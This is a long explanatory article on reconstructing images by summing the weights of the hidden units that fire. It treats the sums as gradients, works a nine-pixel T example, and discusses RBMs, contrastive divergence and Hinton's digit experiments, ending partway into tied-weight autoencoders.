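# Reconstructing an image from the weights of the hidden units it activates

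## Images, weights and firing units

An artificial neural network is a program that computes its answer in layers of small arithmetic units. In a network that recognises images, the first layer takes in the brightness of every pixel, each later layer takes in the results of the one before it, and the last layer gives a score to every label, such as "7" or "whippet". The layers in between are the hidden layers. Engineers choose how many units a hidden layer has, but training determines what each unit responds to. Training is an automatic process that adjusts the network's numbers a little at a time over many example images. Researchers therefore have to work out afterwards what a hidden unit responds to, and how much information about a picture the responses of a whole layer retain.

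Several methods produce an image to show what a hidden unit responds to. The simplest uses only the network's weights, and it works most directly in the first hidden layer, where each unit connects straight to the pixels.

### Pictures as lists of numbers

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, which programs often rescale to run from 0 to 1. Read row by row, the grid becomes a single list, the pixel vector x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Anyone who knows the width of the image can rebuild the grid from this list. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an 800 by 600 colour photograph, which has 1,440,000 numbers.

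Images are lists of numbers, so one can add two images of the same size pixel by pixel, but the totals may not fit the original range. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives the example of a program that brightens a pixel of value 220 by 80. The total, 300, exceeds the maximum of 255, and careless code wraps it round to 44, which turns a bright spot dark. Any image made by adding others needs a rule for converting the totals back into visible greys, and the rule affects what a viewer sees.

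Much of the evidence about hidden units comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits long used as a standard small test for image recognition. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, describe 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, half of them from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so its pixel vector has 784 entries. A value of 0 means background and 255 means ink, whichever colours a figure uses to show them. The makers scaled every digit to fit a 20 by 20 box, then placed its centre of mass in the middle of the frame. This matters because each first-layer weight in a simple network belongs to one fixed pixel position, so a picture of the weights is more likely to resemble a digit if the digits always appear in the same place.

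### What a unit computes

A unit has one number for each of its inputs, its input weights w, and one further number, its bias b. It multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products, and adds the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sum of products is the dot product of the weights and the image, or w·x for short. Li and colleagues work through an image of only four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. Weights of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 with a bias of 1.1 give 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1, which is −96.8. Weights of 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 with a bias of 3.2 give 437.9 for the same image. (In their example these are the scores for "cat" and "dog" in a network without hidden layers, but a hidden unit does the same arithmetic.)

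A function then turns z into the unit's output, called its activation. A threshold unit outputs 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the two totals above would become 0 and 437.9. Both kinds of unit "fire" when z is positive. Older networks often use the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 with no sharp point where firing starts. *Sparse autoencoder* (Ng, 2011) informally counts a sigmoid unit as firing when its output is close to 1.

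The bias sets how large the dot product must be for the unit to fire. A threshold or ReLU unit with a bias of −10 fires only when the dot product exceeds 10.

### Drawing the weights

In a simple MNIST network, every unit in the first hidden layer has 784 weights, one for each pixel. Arranged in rows of 28, the weights form an image in which each weight sits at the position of the pixel it multiplies. Because weights can be negative and pixel values cannot, the image needs its own colour scheme. 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, uses blue for positive weights and red for negative ones, with brightness showing magnitude. Other authors show the lowest weight as black and the highest as white, so zero is some shade of grey.

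In the lesson's example, a unit has positive weights along a short horizontal strip and zeros everywhere else. Its dot product is large for an image with a bright line in that strip, but equally large for one with a big bright blob covering the strip. Negative weights just above and below the strip fix this, because the blob covers them too and they cancel what it gains from the strip. Blue in the drawing therefore marks places where ink pushes the unit towards firing, and red marks places where ink pushes it away from firing, though those places don't have to be blank for the unit to fire.

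These drawings are much easier to read in some trained networks than in others. *Looking inside neural nets*, a chapter of ml4a's online course, starts with an MNIST network that has no hidden layer, so each of the ten digit labels connects directly to the pixels. The ten weight pictures look like blurry digits. With a hidden layer of ten units, the pictures for those units are less familiar, with some looking like pseudo-digits and others like half loops, diagonal lines or holes. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) note in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that first-layer weights often look like pen strokes when the training images are digits, and like edges when they are patches of natural scenes. But in the small classifier in 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, which has two hidden layers of 16 units and gets about 96% of new digits right, the first-layer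 pictures are blobby and close to random, although its creator had hoped for little edges.

### The image that excites a unit most

There is a good mathematical reason to take a unit's weights as a picture of what it responds to. Geometry gives the dot product as

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two lists (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and θ is the angle between them. If every candidate image has the same length, only the angle can vary. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero, and that happens when x is a positive multiple of w. The bias adds the same amount for every image, and the ReLU never puts a smaller total above a larger one, so neither changes which image wins. Among images of fixed length, then, the one proportional to the weights excites the unit most. Erhan and colleagues state this for first-layer units and take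 it as the starting point for their search for the favourite inputs of deeper units, where no such shortcut exists.

Without the condition on length, no image gives the largest dot product, since doubling every pixel value doubles the dot product. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in *How Neural Networks See (Part 1)*, point out that two images that differ only by a constant factor are basically the same picture at different contrast, and they advise scaling all inputs to a similar magnitude before training.

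Suppose a unit receives a 2 by 2 image and has weights of +1 on the top two pixels and −1 on the bottom two, with no bias. An image with a bright top and a black bottom, (1, 1, 0, 0), gives a total of 2. The multiple of the weights with the same length, roughly (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71), gives 2.83, but raw pixel values can't be negative. Among images of that length that a camera could record, the best choice keeps the positive weights and sets the other pixels to zero, which gives (1, 1, 0, 0) again. The negative half of a picture of the weights therefore has no counterpart in the image the unit receives.

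A unit can also fire well below its maximum activation. The same unit fires for (1, 0, 0.9, 0), with a total of 0.1, although that image is a bright column down the left side and looks nothing like a bright top over a dark bottom. In general, a unit fires for every image on one side of a flat boundary, w·x = −b, so its firing shows which side the image is on. The weights give only the direction the boundary faces.

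### The code of an image

A whole layer gives many such facts at once. List which of its units fire for a given image, with a 1 for each unit that fires and a 0 for each that stays silent, and the result is the binary code of that image. Keep the activations themselves in place of the 1s, and the result is the graded code. For a ReLU layer the two have a simple relation, which *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) sets out as a formula: a unit's activation equals its entry in the binary code times its total z. (The formula counts a total of exactly zero as "on", which makes no difference to the activation.)

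*Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) calls the binary version an "activation code", and *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) calls it an "activation pattern". The 2025 paper includes an experiment on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 16 units each. One such layer allows 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different binary codes.

Converting a graded code to a binary one discards information. In a layer without biases, doubling an image's brightness doubles every entry of the graded code but leaves the binary code unchanged. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014) trained networks on MNIST, discarded the activation values, and classified each test digit by finding the training digits with the most similar on/off codes. The results came close to those of the networks' own output layers, so the binary code carries most of what these networks need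 to name the digit. The experiment did not test whether the code also preserves details such as slant and stroke thickness, which are needed to reconstruct the image but may not be needed to name the digit.

### From activations to a label

A classifier has one output unit per label. Each output unit computes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a bias, and the total is its label's score. For example, in ml4a's network with ten hidden units, the output unit for "0" has high weights on hidden units whose weight pictures are bright around the rim, where the ink of a zero tends to lie. Guerzhoy and Zhang describe hidden units as "features" of the data, meaning summaries that are useful for computing the outputs. A feature unit is a hidden unit viewed as responding to some arrangement of its inputs, and a feature layer is a layer of such units.

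The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Li and colleagues use the example of a cat picture for which a network gives "cat" a score of 3.2 and two other labels 5.1 and −1.7. The probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the network chooses the wrong label. The loss, or penalty, for this image is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, which is −log 0.13, or 2.04. If the network gave "cat" a probability of 1, the loss would be 0. Training changes weights and biases throughout the network, including those in hidden layers, to lower the average loss.

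Nothing in that loss compares the image with a picture of any kind. The pixels enter only because the network needs them to compute the scores, and two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, however different their weight pictures look. The rule for updating weights makes the point sharper. In the standard method, which Ng derives, the change to a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of the pixel it multiplies. If a corner pixel is blank in every training image, that product is always zero, and the weight keeps whatever random value it had at the start unless a separate term in the training shrinks it. It will show up in the drawing as speckle that has nothing to do with digits. (An autoencoder, which Ng's notes go on to describe, is a different case: there the training target is the input image itself.)

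3Blue1Brown's small classifier illustrates how much the ability to name a digit can differ from the ability to draw one. Given an image of random noise, the network labels it a 5 as confidently as it labels a real 5. The lesson attributes this largely to the training set-up, in which every image was a clear, centred digit and the loss rewarded only confidence.

The other recurring dataset, ImageNet, is much less tidy. It consists of photographs sorted by the nouns they illustrate. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that it contained 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in August 2014. Most research uses the subset from the annual competition described in their paper, which has 1,000 categories, including 120 dog breeds, and 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. For the classification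 task, each photograph has a single correct label. In the average category, the labelled object takes up about 36% of the image area, so the label leaves most of a typical photograph undescribed.

Networks for such photographs are mostly convolutional, so a first-layer unit has weights for a small window only, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. One can still draw these weights as a small colour patch. Weights in deeper layers are harder to draw. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights* that first-layer weights are easy to view as images because they connect directly to the red, green and blue channels, whereas a deeper unit's weights connect to the many channels of the previous layer, which have no colours of their own.

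The method takes an image, finds the feature units that fire for it, draws each unit's input weights as a picture, and adds the pictures together. People often read the result as a view of what the layer perceives. The question is in which networks, and to what extent, that reading is correct.

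## Adding up the weights of the units that fire

Suppose a layer has m units that connect directly to the pixels. For an image x, zₖ is the total of unit k, sₖ is its entry (1 or 0) in the binary code, and hₖ is its activation. The unit's input weights wₖ form a picture the same size as x, so one can add the weights of several units pixel by pixel.

The active-weight sum counts every firing unit once:

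A(x) = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₘwₘ

The activation-weighted sum multiplies each unit's weights by how strongly the unit fires:

B(x) = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₘwₘ

The signed sum adds the weights of the firing units and subtracts those of the silent ones:

S(x) = (2s₁ − 1)w₁ + (2s₂ − 1)w₂ + … + (2sₘ − 1)wₘ

The factor 2sₖ − 1 is +1 for a firing unit and −1 for a silent one. Multiplying out gives S(x) = 2A(x) − (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ). The image in brackets is the same for every input, so the signed sum S(x) holds the same information as the active-weight sum A(x), although the two can look quite different.

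The active-weight sum depends only on the binary code. As an image gradually brightens, the sum stays fixed until a unit crosses its threshold, and then that unit's whole picture appears at once. In the activation-weighted sum, the same picture fades in because a ReLU's activation starts at zero.

The operation has no standard name, but the formulas appear in work with other aims. *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (Konda, Memisevic and Krueger, 2014) gives the active-weight sum as an approximation to the output of an autoencoder with sigmoid units. It also points out that a hidden unit in an autoencoder both selects which weights take part in the reconstruction and sets the coefficient that multiplies them. The active-weight sum keeps the selection but drops the coefficient.

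### The sums as gradients

Both A and B are also gradients. The gradient of a quantity with respect to an image is an image of the same size, where each pixel's value is how fast the quantity rises as that pixel brightens.

Start with the layer's total activation, H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ, for ReLU units. Brighten pixel i by a tiny amount ε. The total of unit k changes by ε times wₖᵢ, the unit's weight on that pixel. If the unit is firing, its activation changes by the same amount. If it is silent, its activation stays at zero. The change in H is therefore ε times the sum of wₖᵢ over the firing units, which is ε times pixel i of the active-weight sum. Doing this for every pixel gives

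∇H = A(x)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the image.

Now take half the sum of the squared activations, Q = ½(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₘ²). The derivative of ½h² is h times the derivative of h, so a firing unit contributes hₖwₖᵢ at pixel i and a silent one contributes nothing. Hence

∇Q = B(x)

The half is there to cancel the 2 that comes from differentiating a square.

The result for H has a small gap when a unit's total is exactly zero, because a ReLU's graph has a corner there and no single slope. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses the common convention that the slope there is 0, which agrees with counting the unit as silent. A slope of 1 would add the unit's whole picture to A. The choice doesn't affect B, because there the picture is multiplied by the unit's activation, which is zero.

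Both results are cases of a more general rule. If h is any activation function and G is a function whose derivative is h, then adding up h(zₖ)wₖ over all units gives the gradient of G(z₁) + G(z₂) + … + G(zₘ). For a threshold unit, h is a step from 0 to 1 and G is the ReLU, which gives the result for A. For a ReLU, G is half its square, which gives the result for B. Kamyshanska and Memisevic (2013), in *On autoencoder scoring*, used this kind of integration to give each image a score for how well an autoencoder can represent it. Im, Belghanzi and Memisevic (2015), in *Conservativeness of untied auto-encoders*, state the formula for an autoencoder with tied weights, meaning one that uses the same weights to read the image and to redraw it. Its output minus its input is the gradient of

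F(x) = G(z₁) + … + G(zₘ) − ½|x − c|²

where c is the list of biases on the output pixels. F plays the part of an unnormalised log-probability, so moving an image towards its reconstruction moves it uphill towards images the model treats as likelier. In a classifier the same algebra holds for the hidden layer, but nobody has trained the sum of the G terms to mean anything of the kind.

Read as a gradient, the active-weight sum maps where additional brightness would raise the layer's activation. People who read it as a reconstruction take it to show where the brightness already is. The two maps often look alike, partly for a purely algebraic reason. Taking the dot product of A(x) with the image gives

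A(x)·x = H − (the sum of the firing units' biases)

In a layer without biases, this equals H. *Differential Functionalism* cites the corresponding fact for whole ReLU networks without biases, that each output equals the dot product of its gradient and the input, to explain why gradients can resemble the images that produced them. If at least one unit fires and no firing unit has a positive bias, A(x)·x is positive, so the angle between the sum and the image is less than 90 degrees. This is a weak resemblance, and it holds for any weights.

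### A T on nine pixels

A layer small enough to work through by hand shows the difference between the two maps. The images are 3 by 3, with 1 for ink and 0 for background, and there are four ReLU units. Their weights are 1 on the top row, middle column, left column and bottom row respectively, and 0 elsewhere. Every bias is −1.5, so on images containing only 0s and 1s, a unit fires when at least two of its three pixels have ink.

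In the table, semicolons separate the rows of an image, and the totals follow the order top row, middle column, left column, bottom row.

| Input | Totals z | Active-weight sum | Activation-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: (1, 1, 1; 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0) | 1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 | (1, 2, 1; 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0) | (1.5, 3, 1.5; 0, 1.5, 0; 0, 1.5, 0) |
| T without its top-right pixel: (1, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0) | 0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 | (1, 2, 1; 0, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 2, 0.5; 0, 1.5, 0; 0, 1.5, 0) |
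| Diagonal: (1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1) | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | all zeros | all zeros |

For the intact T, the top-row and middle-column units fire, and adding their weights reproduces the letter, except that the top-centre pixel comes out at 2 because both units cover it. If the display rule cuts every value above 1 down to 1, the result is a perfect T, but if it rescales the brightest pixel to white, the rest of the T is mid-grey. Correcting the double counting requires taking account of how the units overlap. The 2 is correct as a gradient, because brightening the top-centre pixel by 0.1 raises both units' activations by 0.1 and so raises H by 0.2.

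The signed sum does worse on the same letter. The silent units are the left column and the bottom row, and subtracting their weights gives (0, 2, 1; −1, 1, 0; −2, 0, −1). This reduces two of the T's five pixels to zero, the top-left in the left column and the bottom-centre in the bottom row. Each unit was silent because it covered only one inked pixel, short of the two required to fire, but subtracting its weights treats every pixel it covers as blank.

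Removing the top-right pixel leaves the top-row unit with two of its three pixels, so the same two units fire and the active-weight sum restores the T. The restored pixel comes entirely from the top-row unit's weights. It would appear whether the ink had gone missing or had never belonged there, so the result can look like a repair even when the letter was not damaged. Of the 512 possible black-and-white images of this size, 36 produce this code and therefore the same picture. One of them is a hook of three pixels, (0, 1, 1; 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 0). Another is the same hook with a stray mark in the bottom-left corner, which the sum leaves out. Completion is useful if the images are mostly Ts, but it is an error for someone who wants to know what was on the page, and they can't detect it from the picture alone.

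The activation-weighted sum shows some of the damage. The top-row unit's activation drops from 1.5 to 0.5, so the corners of the T's bar fade to 0.5 while its stem stays at 1.5. Both corners fade equally, although only one had ink. A T without its top-left pixel would give the same four activations and therefore the same picture, so the picture doesn't show which end of the top row is missing.

The bias also exaggerates the damage, since removing one of the three pixels in the top row cuts the row's brightness by two thirds. Konda and colleagues make the related objection that a negative bias in an autoencoder makes a unit selective but also shifts the coefficient on that unit's weights once it fires. They instead use a threshold only to decide which units take part, then multiply each chosen unit's weights by the plain dot product wₖ·x. For the damaged T, the coefficients would then be 2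 and 3 instead of 0.5 and 1.5. The missing corner would still be restored, and the corners would be two thirds as bright as the stem instead of one third.

The diagonal touches every unit at one pixel but activates none, so both sums are blank. The same is true of a blank page and 66 other black-and-white images. A blank sum therefore shows only that the input contained nothing these four units respond to, not which of the 68 images it was. The signed sum isn't blank here, but it is no more informative because it is the same for all 68 images: the negative of the four units' weights added together.

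The reconstruction can also miss one part of an image while recovering the rest well. No unit has any weight on the middle-right pixel, so a mark there never appears in any of the three sums. For example, the reconstruction of a T with a blot on that pixel is a T without the blot.

The gradient explains why the active-weight sum fills in missing ink for the damaged T but is blank for the diagonal. In the damaged T, the top-right pixel has no ink, but its value in the sum is 1 because ink there would raise the top-row unit's activation. For the diagonal, every unit is 0.5 short of firing, so no small change to a pixel activates a unit, and the gradient is zero at every pixel.

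### Gradients put to use

Adding the gradient to the image in small steps can complete it gradually. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the general method, gradient ascent, which starts from some image and repeatedly adds a small multiple of the gradient of the activation one wants to increase. Suppose we start with the damaged T, add 0.1 times the image's active-weight sum at each step, and cap every pixel at 1. The top-right pixel goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.2, and after ten steps the image is an intact T. Further steps don't change it. The diagonal never changes because its gradient is zero.

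DeepDream, a method that Google engineers published in 2015, does this with photographs and whole layers of a deep network. TensorFlow's tutorial *DeepDream* describes the quantity to increase as the sum of the activations in the chosen layers, though its code takes the mean of each layer so that large layers don't dominate. On a first layer of ReLU units, every step would add a multiple of the active-weight sum. Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a copy of Google's own notebook, instead increases the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared activations. Its code uses each activation as its own gradient, which in a first ReLU layer yields the activation-weighted sum. This is the gradient of half the squared norm, but it points in the same direction as the gradient of the norm, and the notebook rescales every step to a standard size. In deeper layers, the gradient passes back through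 all the layers in between, so the result is no longer a sum of weights that one could draw separately.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) describe in *Inceptionism* how a cloud that looks a little like a bird becomes more like one with each pass, until a detailed bird appears in the sky. They trained the network mostly on pictures of animals, and it tended to produce animals. The T example has the same feedback on a small scale, but its four units can only produce bars.

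Other researchers use the sums to find which pixels matter to a layer when there is no label to explain. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) take the dot product of the layer's fixed activations for the image and its activations for a second, variable image. They then apply any of several importance measures to this number. If the measure is the plain gradient, evaluated where the two images coincide, and the network is a single ReLU layer, the result is the activation-weighted sum. No factor of one half is needed, because only one of the two sets of activations varies. They weight units by activation so that silent units contribute nothing and strongly active units contribute most.

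Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, average the gradients of all the units in a representation. For one ReLU layer, this average is the active-weight sum divided by the number of units. They call it the most straightforward way to explain a representation with gradients and use it as a baseline for their own masking method, which hides random parts of the image 3,000 times and measures how much the representation changes. They tested both methods on ResNet50, a deep network, where the averaged gradient is related to the active-weight sum but not the same. With the version of ResNet50 trained on labels, the most important pixel fell on a labelled object in 67.1% of images from one standard photo collection for the averaged gradient, and in 72.6% for masking. When 13 people chose their preferred explanation for each of ten images, masking got 79 of the 130 votes and the averaged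 gradient got 9. Some participants said that the gradient pictures highlighted edges, while the masking pictures covered the object. The comparison tests how well the methods locate objects, which is less demanding than reconstructing them, and averaging gradients was mediocre even at locating them.

None of these procedures searches for an image that would produce the same activations. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) calls that search input reconstruction and separates it from methods that work backwards from an activation to the pixels that contributed to it. The sums belong with the backward methods, so the image they produce need not give the activations it was made from. Feeding the T's active-weight sum, with the 2 left in, back into the layer gives 2.5 for each of the two firing units,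 compared with 1.5 for the original T.

### From the picture to what the layer "perceives"

It is natural to describe these pictures in terms of seeing. According to *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units*, one of Geoffrey Hinton's University of Toronto lecture slides on neural networks, adding together a subset of the learned features reconstructs any handwritten 2 very accurately. Another slide, *How well can we reconstruct the digit images*, shows reconstructions from binary features in a network trained on a single digit class. It includes the remark "the network tries to see every image as a 2" beside the images of an unfamiliar digit. Mordvintsev and colleagues sum up their instruction to a layer as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" *Differential Functionalism* goes furthest, connecting such pictures, in which each pixel holds a rate of change, with the structure of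 conscious experience.

Saying that the sum shows what the layer perceives is harmless as a figure of speech, but the literal claim depends on four premises. None of these follows from the formulas above, and each needs testing on real networks.

1. A firing unit signals the presence of what its weights depict. In the T example this would mean that whenever the top-row unit fires, the image contains a top row.

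2. The units' contributions can simply be added. The sum treats each unit's picture as a separate piece of the image, like a tracing on its own transparent sheet, and assumes that stacking the sheets gives the whole.

3. The picture reflects what the network learned. Nobody trained the four units in the T example, and their sum drew a good T all the same. If the picture is to count as the network's own view of an image, it has to depend on what training put into the weights.

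4. The rest of the network uses what the picture shows. Neither A nor B contains a single weight from any later layer. A classifier could give the top-row unit a weight of zero in every label's score, and the bar of the T would still be in the picture.

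## Feature layers trained to redraw their input

Some networks learn by comparing an image with their reconstruction of it, which a classifier's loss does not do. In one of them, the restricted Boltzmann machine, the active-weight sum is part of the formula that defines the network. Geoffrey Hinton's digit demonstrations used networks of this kind.

### One set of weights, two directions

A restricted Boltzmann machine, or RBM, has a layer of pixels and a layer of feature units. Every pixel connects to every feature unit, but there are no connections within a layer. Each connection has a single weight, and the network uses it both ways: from pixels to features to decide which features fire, and from features to pixels to draw an image. The units are binary and partly random. A unit computes its total in the usual way, but the total t only sets the probability that the unit turns on, through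 the logistic function (the S-shaped sigmoid curve):

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −4 gives 0.02.

Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gives the formulas for both directions. Write sₖ for feature k's entry in the binary code, wₖᵢ for its weight on pixel i, bₖ for its bias and aᵢ for the pixel's own bias. Then

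P(sₖ = 1, given the image) = σ(bₖ + wₖ₁x₁ + … + wₖₙxₙ)

P(xᵢ = 1, given the code) = σ(aᵢ + s₁w₁ᵢ + … + sₘwₘᵢ)

Everything after aᵢ in the second formula is pixel i of the active-weight sum. The network's drawing is therefore the active-weight sum plus a fixed picture made of the pixel biases, with the total at each pixel squashed into the range from 0 to 1.

The addition comes from how an RBM assigns probabilities. Each joint setting of pixels and features has an energy, which is minus the sum of the biases of all pixels and features that are on and the weights between every pixel and feature that are both on. The probability of a setting is proportional to e raised to minus its energy. If pixel i switches on while everything else stays fixed, the energy falls by t = aᵢ + s₁w₁ᵢ + … + sₘwₘᵢ. The pixel is therefore eᵗ times as likely to be on as off, which makes its probability of being on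 the logistic function of t. The features' contributions to t add because the energy has a term for each pair of a pixel and a feature but none for larger groups.

For photographs, whose pixels take many values, Hinton's guide recommends rescaling each pixel to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and leaving out the squashing. The reconstructed image is then exactly the sum of the active features' weights plus a constant image made up of the pixel biases.

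The four-unit layer that drew a T works as an RBM if all its weights and biases are ten times larger and every pixel has a bias of −5. Given the T, the top-row and middle-column units have totals of 15 and almost certainly fire, while the other two have totals of −5 and fire less than 1% of the time. When the network redraws the T, a pixel covered by one firing unit has a total of 5 and a probability of 0.993 of being on. The top-centre pixel, which both firing units cover, has a total of 15 and a probability of practically 1, so double counting no longer makes it twice as bright as the others. The other faults remain because the squashing acts on the same sum. The network still fills in the missing corner of a damaged T and leaves out a blot on the middle-right pixel.

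Some of what appears in a reconstruction may come from the pixel biases rather than the features. Hinton suggests starting each bias at log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of training images in which that pixel is on. With these biases and no active features, the network produces the average training image.

### Contrastive divergence

Ideally, training would make the training images as probable as possible under the network. The slope of their log probability with respect to each weight is how often its pixel and feature are on together when training images drive the network, minus how often they are on together when the network runs freely. Running freely means alternately updating features from pixels and pixels from features until the starting image no longer matters, which takes a long time. Contrastive divergence, a shortcut Hinton proposed in 2002, stops after one round of these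 updates.

1. Set the pixels to a training image.
2. Compute each feature's probability and turn the feature on or off at random with that probability.
3. Draw a reconstruction from the features that are on.
4. Compute the features again, this time from the reconstruction.
5. Strengthen the weight between every pixel and feature that were on together for the training image, and weaken the weight between every pair that were on together for the reconstruction.

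As a formula, with ε for a small step size and angle brackets for averages over training images, the last step is

change in wₖᵢ = ε(⟨xᵢsₖ⟩ for the data − ⟨xᵢsₖ⟩ for the reconstruction)

Suppose a feature is on for both the training image and its reconstruction. If a pixel has ink in the training image but a probability of only 0.3 in the reconstruction, the weight between the feature and the pixel rises by 0.7ε. If the pixel is blank in the training image but has a probability of 0.9 in the reconstruction, the weight falls by 0.9ε. Those probabilities depend on all the active features together, so the rule corrects each feature's picture to account for what the others contribute. Training therefore helps make it true that the units' pictures can be added, which is only an assumption in most networks.

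The rule also reduces the kind of speckle that a classifier leaves in its weights on pixels that are always blank. If a weight in an RBM makes a corner that should be blank show up in reconstructions, the last step lowers that weight until the corner fades.

Hinton insists that the features in step 2 must be 0 or 1 during training. A feature that kept its probability could pass a finely graded number to the pixels, whereas a binary feature conveys at most one bit. Training therefore uses the active-weight sum rather than the activation-weighted one.

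Contrastive divergence does not minimise the pixel error, so saying that the network learns to make its reconstructions accurate slightly exaggerates. According to Hinton's guide, the method does not follow the slope of any function, and reconstruction error is a "very poor measure" of progress. When the weights are large, one round of updates barely changes the image, so the reconstruction stays close to the original even if the images the network generates when running freely look nothing like the data. A good reconstruction is decent evidence that the code has kept the image, but weaker evidence that the network has a good model of digits.

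### Fifty features and the digit 2

Hinton's slides in *An efficient way to learn deep generative models* show how a network's weights change as it trains only on handwritten 2s. The network has 50 binary feature neurons, each connected to all 256 pixels of a 16 by 16 image. The weights start small and random so that the features can become different from one another. After a few hundred images, many of the weight pictures look like a whole 2. With more training, most of them shrink to local features. One, for example, has positive weights where the top of a 2 goes and negative weights around it. According to the caption on the final weights, each neuron learns a different feature.

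The network then redraws images it was not trained on. New 2s come out well, though slightly blurred. One had a small hook at the top, which is smudged in the reconstruction. Digits from other classes come out changed. A 3 turns into something closer to a 2, because none of the features represents the cusp in the middle of a 3. The remark that "the network tries to see every image as a 2" refers to this result. The same mechanism repaired the damaged T. The 3 shares some strokes with a 2, so features for those strokes fire, and each contributes its whole picture, including parts that the 3 lacks.

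The evidence consists entirely of pictures. Hinton's slides don't report pixel errors, the number of test images or how he chose the examples. They also don't show the image produced by the pixel biases alone. In a network trained only on 2s, the biases could well resemble a faint average 2, which would appear in every reconstruction regardless of which features fired. Drawing the biases alone, or with 20 features picked at random, would have shown how much of the "2" came from the code.

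Earlier work with the same kind of network suggests that the effect depends heavily on the number of features. In *Recognizing Hand-written Digits Using Hierarchical Products of Experts*, Mayraz and Hinton trained a separate RBM for each of the ten MNIST digits, using 4,400 examples per digit and between 25 and 500 features. They gave 7s to the network for 9s and 9s to the network for 7s. With 25 features, both networks drew stereotyped digits. With 100, the reconstructions were much better, though the network for 9s sometimes closed the loop of a 7 and the network for 7s opened the loop of a 9. With 500, the network for 7s redrew 9s almost perfectly. They suggest that a network reconstructs more or less any image better as its features become more varied and more local. They again judged the reconstructions from pictures.

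"Sees every image as a 2" describes a small network with few features to draw with. A network that redraws a 9 well may not treat it as a normal member of the class it was trained on. When Mayraz and Hinton classified digits by comparing the scores from all ten models, larger networks did better, even though they were also better at redrawing the wrong digits. With three levels of features per digit, the error rate fell from 3.8% with 25 features per level to 1.7% with 500. They expected that a network for 2s would have very different feature activities for a 3, even when it redraws the 3 well. If they are right, the feature activities contain information about how unusual the image is that is lost in the redrawn image.

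Mayraz and Hinton's journal version, *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Hierarchical Products of Experts*, pictures the weights of 18 randomly chosen features from each of two networks for 3s, one with 100 features and one with 500. The features are quite local, and they remove ink as well as add it. The largest weights have a magnitude of about 4.5, so one firing feature can raise a pixel's probability of being inked from 0.5 to about 0.99, or lower it to about 0.01.

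Some features of a larger RBM don't look like strokes. One feature in a network with 500 units, trained on all ten digits, has positive weights near the bottom of the frame and negative weights in a row 21 pixels higher. MNIST digits fit in a box 20 pixels high, so a digit with ink at the lower position can't have any in the higher row. The feature is useful in a reconstruction, but its picture shows a rule about where ink can go rather than a recognisable part of a digit.

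In *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, Hinton generates an image from the internal state of a deeper digit network to show what it "has in mind", and says that he doesn't mean "mind" metaphorically. He defines a mental state as the state of a hypothetical world in which the internal representation would be accurate perception. By this definition, the 50-feature network literally "sees" a 3 as a 2 if the 3 puts it into a state that would be accurate if the page held something like a 2. This use of "sees" concerns only what the state represents and doesn't require the network to experience anything.

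The method also has a limit in the deeper network. Hinton trains the layers one at a time, using the same weights to recognise and to generate, then separates the two sets of weights and fine-tunes them independently. After that, the network generates images with the generating weights, so summing the input weights no longer gives the image the network itself would generate.

### Autoencoders with shared weights

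An autoencoder also learns to redraw its input, usually without the randomness. An encoder turns the image into activations h, and a decoder turns the activations back into an image. Larochelle (2012), in *Autoencoders*, sets out the version with tied, or shared, weights. With sigmoid units, the decoder computes for pixel i

σ(cᵢ + h₁w₁ᵢ + … + hₘwₘᵢ)

where cᵢ is the pixel's bias. The activations are graded here, so this is the activation-weighted sum plus a constant picture, squashed as in an RBM.

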